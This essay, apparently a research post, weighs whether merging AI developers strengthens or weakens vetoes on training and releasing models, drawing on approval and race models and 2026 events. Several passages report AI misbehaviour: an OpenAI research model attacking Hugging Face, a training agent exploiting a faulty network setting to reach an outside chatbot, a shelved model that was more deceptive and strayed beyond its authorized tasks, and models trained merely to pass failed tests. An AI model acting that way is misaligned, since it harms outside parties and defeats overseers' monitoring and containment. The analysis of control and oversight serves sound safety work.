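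In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate. METR, which had extensive non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

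A well-informed outside evaluator can also cause shared mistakes. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so a flaw in its methods could affect the assessments of all four companies. Other people can't always check its work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers advance faster. A regulator who read only the public version would have to trust METR's judgment. To reach an independent verdict, the regulator would need access to the same evidence and enough expertise to run different tests.

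## Does merging developers add or remove vetoes?

A regulator with its own evidence can't make AI releases safer unless it also has the power to stop a release. The same is true of the people inside a merged developer, and a merger can take that power away from them. For example, five companies with two vetoes each could easily become one company whose chief executive alone decides what to release.

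### What counts as a project, a reviewer and an approval

In most of the calculations so far, the project is the release of a model. But developers also decide whether to train a model and whether to let their own staff use it, and both decisions can do harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, gives the details.

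| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In an isolated environment without internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Staff use | On real tasks, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, automated filters and monitoring |
| Release | With outside users and organizations | Alignment, automated filters and later investigations |

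Whether a model is a good project can change from one stage to the next. For example, a model that tries to copy itself to other computers may do no damage in a sealed environment but a great deal once it can reach the company's systems. The share of good projects, the reviewers' error rates and the harm ratio therefore need separate values for each decision.

Job titles don't reliably show who counts as a reviewer. If a model can go ahead after someone refuses it, that person is only an adviser. If it can go ahead while someone does nothing, that person has at most a right to halt it.

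### Five developers or one

Suppose five developers have the same unsafe model, or close copies of it, and each has two layers of review as skilled as those in the running example. Each developer releases the model with probability 9%. By Sah and Stiglitz's formula for parallel chains, at least one of the five releases it with probability 1 − 0.91⁵, or 38%. Nobody seems to have applied the formula to a merger of AI developers, so the comparison in the table is an inference from the formula.

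| Arrangement | Safe models released | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, two vetoes each | 99% | 38% |
| Five developers, four vetoes each | 93% | 4% |
| One project, one decisive leader | 80% | 30% |
| One project, two vetoes | 64% | 9% |
| One project, four vetoes | 41% | 0.8% |

A merger that keeps two vetoes cuts the share of unsafe models released from 38% to 9%. It adds no veto, since an unsafe model needs two approvals both before and after. The share falls because the other four developers no longer get a chance to approve the model. Safe models lose those chances too, so this merger is worthwhile only if the harm ratio is above about 11.

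If the merged project's leader can overrule everyone else, the share of unsafe models released falls only to 30%. The merger then removes a veto as well as the second chances, and it is worthwhile only if the harm ratio exceeds about 23. Many people worried about AGI would estimate a far higher ratio, so they could still prefer one decisive leader to five competitors, though they would give up most of what a merger could achieve.

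The five developers could also become safer without merging. If each had four vetoes, together they would release fewer unsafe models and many more safe ones than the merged project with two vetoes. This would take up to twenty reviewers instead of two, and a merged project with twenty reviewers could do even better by using a committee. However, none of the five developers has a reason to add the vetoes while its competitors don't.

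### When developers train different models

The 38% figure applies to a model that all five developers have, perhaps because thieves copied it, its maker published it, or all five used the same training method. Usually, though, competing developers train their own models and review only those. A rejected model then stays with its developer, whereas a rejected project in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy moves to the next company, so the danger comes from the number of models.

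If five developers each train one model and each model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, two vetoes at each company leave a 4.4% chance that at least one unsafe model is released. A merged project that trains five models and has two vetoes has the same 4.4% chance. If a single leader who decides alone replaces the two vetoes, the chance rises to 14%. The merger makes releases safer only if the project adds vetoes or trains fewer models. If it kept two vetoes and trained one model, the chance would fall to 0.9%.

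Whether the five models are unsafe for the same reason makes little difference. If a shared training method makes all of them unsafe 10% of the time and none of them unsafe the rest of the time, the chance of at least one unsafe release is 3.8%, compared with 4.4% if each model is unsafe independently. In both cases, having more models reviewed separately makes an unsafe release more likely, because each review is another chance to approve an unsafe model by mistake.

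A merged project might train fewer models, because it could stop companies from duplicating one another's work. But it might also train more, because it would have all their computing power and could use it to run more experiments. A merger agreement could limit the number of models.

### Trying again after a refusal

A single AGI project can also give an unsafe AI model several chances to be approved. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, no firm evaluates the same project twice, but real developers can retest an AI model they have rejected, and they have commercial reasons to do so.

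If two layers review an unsafe model ten times and their errors are independent each time, the model passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%. With five reviews, the probability is 38%, the same as for five separate developers. A merged project whose impatient leader keeps resubmitting a model could therefore recreate the polyarchy that the merger was supposed to end, and nobody outside the project would be there to notice.

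A pass on the tenth attempt deserves much less trust than a pass on the first. A model that passes two layers on its first attempt is 64 times as likely to be safe as unsafe. One that passes only after nine refusals is about 66 times as likely to be unsafe as safe, because nearly all safe models would have passed sooner. If the project discards its record of refusals, the certificate looks the same in both cases.

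Keeping a record of earlier refusals would fix much of the problem. If both reviewers vote in all ten rounds, the project has 20 verdicts, which it can treat like the votes of a committee of 20. Requiring 14 approvals would then release 91% of safe models and only 0.03% of unsafe ones. Retesting produces useful evidence, but it is a mistake to count an approval and ignore the refusals that came before it.

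Resubmission can even help if the chain of vetoes is long enough. A project with seven vetoes releases 21% of safe models on the first attempt. Allowing ten attempts raises this to 90%, while the share of unsafe models released rises from 0.02% to 0.2%. At a harm ratio of 1,000, the net value per thousand candidates rises from 167 to 596. The project would lose this protection if it made an exception and released a model with two approvals.

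These figures assume that reviewers make independent errors on each attempt, which is unlikely when the same reviewers look at the same evidence. If they repeated their verdicts, ten attempts would be no more dangerous than one. Developers also usually change a model before trying again. If the change fixes the problem, refusing to review the model again would be wasteful. But if the developer has only trained the model to pass the test it failed, the model is just as dangerous and the danger is harder to recognize. Testing revised models in ways their developers couldn't prepare for would help reviewers tell these cases apart.

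### Harm before release

A release review comes too late if a model does damage during training or while staff are using it. The OpenAI model mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model, and according to 日本時事新聞 the company had no plans to release it. Adding more vetoes on release would therefore not have stopped the attack.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. In the approval model's terms, this was a wrongful approval at the research stage, though perhaps nobody at OpenAI thought of it as an approval. The company now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6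 Sol. This adds a reviewer at the research stage and increases the computing power needed by about 20%.

The timing of approvals can greatly affect the amount of harm. Suppose release needs seven approvals, but staff can use a model after the first, and a tenth of an unsafe model's harm happens during staff use. At a harm ratio of 1,000, the 30 unsafe models that staff use per thousand candidates would do 3,000 units of harm during that use, while releases would do only about 20. Requiring all seven approvals before staff use would reduce the 3,000 units to about 2.

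Staff could then use only 189 of the safe models instead of 720, and release reviewers would lose evidence about how models behave in real work. OpenAI uses this evidence when it decides whether to release a model. So it probably makes sense to put some vetoes before staff use and others after, with more of them before if a model could do irreversible damage inside the company.

OpenAI's rules already treat the stages differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required sufficient safeguards before deployment for models with "High" dangerous capabilities, and also during development for models with "Critical" capabilities, whether or not the company planned to release them. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses definitions from Californian and EU law, applies its risk process to externally deployed models, but to internal use only in some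 cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

That would require someone to approve continued training, which otherwise tends to go on until somebody stops it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but, according to 日本時事新聞, stopping the job took two and a half hours.

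OpenAI has since built a central system, called the Control Room, that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If the system fails, frontier models' output also stops. A model therefore needs continuing permission to run, so the arrangement is more like a required approval than an ordinary right to halt. But someone still has to give the order, and in September people took much longer than 35 seconds to give it.

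### Who can stop a model now

A company can have fewer vetoes than its organization chart suggests. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's safety and security committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, but its November account still includes the group, which may check decisions at each stage, and the committee, which oversees them.

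In the model's terms, the leadership holds the veto, not the advisory group, when it can reject the group's advice. The board committee is a second reviewer to the extent that it examines the decision itself, rather than hearing about it later, and can reverse an approval before the AI model moves on. A second reviewer who examined only half of all AI models and approved the rest unexamined would cut the share of unsafe models released from 30% to 19.5%, while one who examined them all would cut it to 9%.

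OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their findings could help OpenAI's leadership review models better, but these outside assessors would add a veto only if an objection from one of them could hold a model back.

Other developers also promise to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the right safeguards are ready, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR also found that policies commonly set out when evaluations must take place and provide for internal and external oversight. Each company's policy is different, as METR stresses, so a merged developer would have to choose among them or write a new one.

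The choice could change how often a merged project evaluates its models. In September 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse compared how much "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency, could grow before a company had to evaluate a model again. OpenAI's limit was a doubling, Anthropic's a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would have to run six evaluations, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. A merged project that adopted the loosest schedule would evaluate its models less often than most of its predecessors had. An evaluation is a veto only if a bad result stops the training.

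### A government veto over several developers

Governments can require another approval without merging developers. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that before June 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models for national security risks before release. The five competitors therefore shared a tester, though it may not have had the power to block a release.

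President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 extended this arrangement. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the order directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyberattack abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The government could have access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before their release to other trusted partners, which it would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and Lawfare describes worries at the time that a voluntary review could turn into licensing. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

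The order therefore added no veto on paper, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls as one, barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Access returned on July 1.

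At the government's request, OpenAI then limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration cleared the model for a broad launch twelve days later, on July 8. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had also concluded that the supposedly voluntary program was a preapproval system. The two think tanks have quite different politics, and their reading fits what happened. OpenAI could perhaps have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

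Suppose a government reviewer judges as well as the others in the running example, and its verdict on a kind of model binds all five developers. The share of unsafe models released would fall from 38% to 11%, while 80% of safe models would still be released. Merging the developers under one decisive leader would also release 80% of safe models, but 30% of unsafe ones. A merged project with two vetoes would release 9% of unsafe models, slightly fewer than with the government reviewer, but only 64% of safe ones.

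Even extreme caution doesn't require a merger in this model. At a harm ratio of 1,000, six government vetoes over the five developers would have a net value of about 207 per thousand candidates, compared with 167 for the best simple hierarchy in a merged project. However, the government would have to recognize when two companies had essentially the same model, and its reviewers would need their own evidence.

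### Objections to the government's veto

A voluntary review can't stop a developer who doesn't want to take part. This is the main criticism of the executive order in a Just Security article, which notes that a cooperative company may change its mind and a reckless one may never cooperate. The objection is weaker for American companies since June, when export controls turned out to be compulsory. Neither those controls nor a merger of American developers would help with a foreign developer.

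The government's tests also look for particular dangers. If they concentrate on cyberattacks, the government will probably approve a model that is dangerous for some other reason. If half of unsafe models are dangerous in ways that the government doesn't test for, and it approves all of those, the five developers would release 24% of unsafe models instead of 11%.

Anthropic objected that the government was too strict and explained too little. The letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company believed rested on one narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It had found that other public models could do the same things without a workaround. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models. Its account of the danger is not neutral, because it wanted its models back, but a developer does need to know what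 a fault is in order to repair it.

The lack of clear legal limits is a more serious problem. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. In mid-October the government still hadn't published its framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it was unclear which models it covered. Conner's Center for American Progress article warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favored competitor release its own. The model describes honest mistakes, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who uses a veto to reward friends, and more accurate testing wouldn't prevent that favoritism.

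Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept that the government may need to block some models. Anthropic wants a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress.

An override would weaken the veto, because it could only overturn refusals. If Congress considered every refusal and judged no better than the other reviewers, the share of unsafe models released would rise from 11% to 19%. In practice it would consider very few, so the increase would be much smaller. That increase may be worth accepting to prevent abuse, and courts could limit it further by reviewing only whether officials had followed the law, not whether the model was safe.

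A government takeover of the developers could remove the outside veto. At present, officials who review a model work for a different organization from the people who built it. In a government-run project, both groups might answer to the same president, who could want the model finished quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board, which would get its authority from Congress, is one way to restore that veto.

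## Does a single project face less pressure to approve?

Even reviewers with secure vetoes may hesitate to use them if they think a refusal won't prevent harm. Sah and Stiglitz left incentives out of their models, but a developer that expects a competitor to release a similar AI model has a reason to accept more risk. A merger would remove that reason, unless the merged project still had a rival.

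### How safe does a model have to be?

As before, releasing a model does more good than harm on average only if the odds that it is safe exceed the harm ratio, h. If u is the chance that it is unsafe, this means

u < 1 / (1 + h).

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the developer should release the model only when the chance that it is unsafe is below 1%.

Now suppose the developer believes that if its model is unsafe, a rival would cause the same harm anyway with probability c. Holding the model back then prevents the harm only with probability 1 − c, so the limit becomes

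u < 1 / [1 + (1 − c)h].

| Chance that a rival causes the same harm anyway | Highest acceptable chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |

A developer that reasons this way also wants to require fewer approvals before release. In the running example, four vetoes are best at a harm ratio of 99. A developer that counts only a tenth of the harm would choose two, and would release 9% of unsafe models instead of 0.8%. With all the harm counted, two vetoes produce a loss of 315 units per thousand candidates, compared with a gain of 288 from four.

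The higher limit depends on questionable assumptions. It assumes that a second unsafe model adds nothing to the harm done by the first, which makes sense for human extinction but not for cyberattacks, where two dangerous models can do more damage than one. It also assumes that the developer counts the whole benefit of its own release, although a rival might have provided much of that benefit anyway. If the rival would provide it with the same 90% probability, the release adds only a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, and the limit falls back to 1%. A company still has reason to count the full benefit, because it earns nothing from its rival's model, but the public cares much less about which company supplies a safe model.

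Developers may also misjudge what their rivals will do. Suppose a developer puts c at 90% and so releases a model that has a 5% chance of being unsafe. It expects an average gain of about 0.5 units, but if c is actually 50%, it faces an average loss of about 1.5. Such beliefs can also be self-fulfilling. Two developers with models like this would both hold back if each trusted the other to hold back, and would both release if neither trusted the other.

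*Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the belief that someone else is racing, or soon will be, among the assumptions behind the case for a race. The Manhattan Project suggests that this belief can be mistaken. Its leaders feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but Hitler decided not to pursue one, according to the memoirs of Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, which Polborn cites in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). Speer gave as one reason that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't promise that the chain reaction would stay under control.

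### What race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then avoids disaster with probability s. If it does, each losing team gets a payoff of 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team values this outcome as much as winning, and at 1 it considers the outcome as bad as disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model.

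Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and sets its safety at s. The other team can win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. With enmity e, it prefers this to losing if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader must therefore keep its safety at or below Δ/e to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2, it avoids disaster half of the time if enmity is 0.4, but only 20% of the time if enmity is 1.

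*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, looks more closely at the number of competitors. The model assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. A catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one caused it.

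When more firms divide the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected payoff from reaching AGI is negative. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes philosophy students who, once they understand the argument that AI could end humanity, ask "Why are we still building this?" Dziuda answers, in UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the paper, that a firm that dropped out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

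Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra computing power can make AGI safer, because the firms can devote more to safety as well as speed. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk after a merger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances, but their results don't support every merger. They find that binding commitments or a cautious public project can also improve welfare.

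Polborn's earlier model also makes a single developer the safest arrangement, but there the worst number is two. Each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and the least restricted version determines the risk for everyone. The temptation to loosen restrictions is proportional to

(N − 1)π / [N(N + π)],

where N is the number of developers and π is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe. With one developer the temptation is zero. If π is 0.01, it is about a third weaker with five developers than with two, because one developer's small advantage is less likely to decide a crowded contest. Two is the worst number whenever π is below 1. The two papers therefore agree that one developer takes less risk than two, but they disagree about whether two take less risk than six, as an author of the Forethought note had guessed.

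*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the labs shared a rule on how much computing power each spends on capability research, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. These results only illustrate how large the effect of competition could be, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research.

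Even a developer without rivals might not stop where the public would want. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn more as their technology advances but risk a disaster that ends all profits. A monopolist keeps developing as long as the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the risk of disaster over the same period. For example, it would continue if another month of development would raise profits by 5% and carried a 3% risk of disaster. Two competitors never stop earlier than the monopolist would. Removing the competitor can therefore lead to an earlier stop, but the monopolist still weighs the danger only against its own profits.

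### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original 2023 safety policy to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, it replaced this commitment with safeguards it expects to achieve on its own and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following unilaterally.

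Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that developers face a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The world could then become less safe, because the careful developer could no longer do leading safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead."

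The policy also allows something close to the discount for rivals in the release rule. Anthropic may argue that its models add less risk than they seem to, given the risks that other companies' models unavoidably pose. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on this argument, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's risk report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic therefore requires extra approvals when competition gives it the strongest reason to relax its standards. The extra approvals would help less if all the reviewers overestimated the company's rivals in the same way.

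In an appendix, Anthropic says that if it had a model capable of greatly accelerating AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development and deployment until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic is thus saying directly that it would be stricter without close rivals, but nobody has yet seen whether it would keep its word.

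Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides competition. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and American politics had turned against regulation. One company also couldn't achieve some safeguards alone. For example, a RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible." A merged project with government help might achieve better security, but its tests would be just as ambiguous.

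With this change, Anthropic, a leading developer, weakened a rule and gave competition as a reason, but that doesn't show that it released a model it would otherwise have held back. The company wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful developers moved ahead, had not yet arisen.

### OpenAI pauses and shelves a model

OpenAI showed later in the year that a competing developer can still refuse. In August, after its models attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). It paused again from September 20 to October 1, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access.

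OpenAI also gave up a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as explaining that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

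These decisions show that refusal is possible under competition, but they can't show how often OpenAI approves unsafe models. A careful reviewer who approves 30% of unsafe models refuses 70% of them, while one whom competition has pushed into approving 60% still refuses 40%. The careful reviewer is less than twice as likely to refuse a given unsafe model, so a single refusal is only weak evidence of careful review.

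The pauses may also have required only a modest commercial sacrifice. They lasted less than a month in total, and customers might have disliked a model that deceived them and exceeded its instructions. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that seemed likely to give OpenAI a lasting lead, but that had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Short pauses by a leading developer also fit some race models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can settle into a pattern in which the leader races a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up, while the firm that is behind keeps racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect in human participants. OpenAI's restraint while it had one of the strongest models therefore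 doesn't show what it would do if it fell behind.

### Developers ask for outside restraint

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," Hassabis answered. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

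OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

Fudenberg and Koh explain how firms could want a pause and still not stop. When the danger is high relative to the profits from continuing, each firm prefers to stop if the other does too. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, and both know that the other is rational, they stop in time. Both may race until there is a disaster if they learn too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind of firm that never stops.

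Developers lose little by asking for restraint, however, and may ask for rules they expect never to get. The New York politician Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Bueno de Mesquita suggests, less cynically, that firms may support common rules because the rules would relieve them of pressure to sacrifice safety. One company could have both motives, and we can't tell them apart from public statements.

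The rules that developers have accepted so far don't limit speed. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown.

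### A race between states

A merger of American developers would end the race among them but not the race with China. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

An official who believes this sees a large loss in holding back a safe model. Suppose the delay carries a 50% chance of a defeat that does 20 units of harm. Releasing a safe model is then worth 11 units instead of 1. If a disaster does 99 units of harm, the highest acceptable chance of one rises from 1% to 10%. If the official also thinks there is a 90% chance that China would cause the same disaster anyway, the limit rises to 53%. The numbers are only illustrative, but a single project that reasoned this way could accept more risk than the companies it replaced.

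The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman leads to a similar worry. If the leading American company's closest rival is another American company, a merger removes the main pressure on it to cut back on safety. But if its closest rival is already a hostile foreign state, a merger helps only by widening the lead over that state, and Davidson and Hadshar were uncertain whether it would.

Secrecy would add to the problem, because foreign officials can test a model that a company sells to the public but may not notice when a secret government project stops training. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of delay in learning that a rival has stopped can keep both sides racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race for superintelligence would leave less time for alignment work and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety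 research.

In a 2025 model, the research organization RAND weighs the perceived advantage of reaching AGI first against the perceived risks, and suggests that states' incentives will continue to favor acceleration. That depends on how large the advantage really is. *Against racing to AGI* points out that losing the race would be much less frightening if AGI didn't give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. Defeat would then count as a loss of far fewer than 20 units, and the acceptable risk would fall back toward 1%.

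A wartime project can still set a strict limit. Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not proceed if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million. Under the release rule, that limit implies a harm ratio of about 333,000. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the project went ahead.

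Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy," because the real question was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. The first test of a dry-fuel hydrogen bomb later released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated, because they had misjudged how one ingredient would react. A strict limit therefore gives little protection if the people who want to go ahead also make the estimate and have no good way to check it.

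### Deadlines, sunk costs and the missing competitor

Political deadlines can put pressure on a single project even without a foreign rival. A president who had promised AGI before an election might gain far more from a release in October than from one in December. If the earlier date made a release worth five times as much to the president, he or she would accept almost a 5% chance of disaster instead of 1%, although the public would gain nothing extra. NASA faced similar pressure to launch because politicians controlled its budget and wanted frequent flights.

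Officials who had defended a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars could find it hard to explain why they had nothing to show for it. That could push them to approve the model, although the money is gone either way and shouldn't affect the decision. A company that trains several models can shelve one and release the next, as OpenAI did, but a project that had put most of its resources into one model would have more trouble admitting failure. The Manhattan Project was started because of competition with Germany, yet it tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan was a reason to continue, so the investment already made can't fully explain why the project went on.

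A sole developer would also have no competitor to outdo it on safety. Anthropic's policy commits it to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if the safeguard is clearly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. Without competitors, that commitment would never apply. Davidson and Hadshar made the related point that rivals can expose one another's malpractice. A cautious public project like the one UChicago Harris describes would avoid this problem, because it would work alongside private firms and encourage them to be more careful.

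The running example shows how strong these pressures would have to be to cancel the benefit of a merger. If five developers all have the same unsafe model and each has two reviewers with a veto, there is a 38% chance that at least one developer releases it. For a merged project with two such reviewers, the chance is 9%. The merged project loses its advantage only if pressure raises each reviewer's chance of approving an unsafe model from 30% to about 61%. If the merged project instead has one leader who decides alone, a rise from 30% to 38% in the leader's chance of approving is enough.

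### Would a sponsor respect its own vetoes?

A sponsor could also overrule reviewers' refusals without influencing their judgment. Suppose a project has four vetoes, but the government overrules one refusal in ten, whether the model is safe or not. The project then releases 10.7% of unsafe models instead of 0.8%, which is more than it would release with only two vetoes that nobody could overrule. At a harm ratio of 99, a gain of 288 units per thousand candidates becomes a loss of about 640.

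The argument over Anthropic's policy shows how easily this can happen without anyone breaking a written rule. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had specifically warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause.

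Critics in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. This critic argued that a policy the company could change at any time was not a commitment, so a pause depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that he had written openly about escape clauses.

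The critic seems right about who held the power, whether or not Anthropic broke a promise. The policy could make a pause more likely, but the company's leadership kept the final decision. By July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, so the company had revised it four more times in less than five months.

A government that owned the only AGI project would have even more freedom. Anthropic had to explain itself to employees, customers and critics, some of whom could go to a competitor. A government could change a secret charter without telling anyone outside. If it had created the project to beat China, it would be most tempted to change the charter when the reviewers refused a model that seemed likely to win the race.
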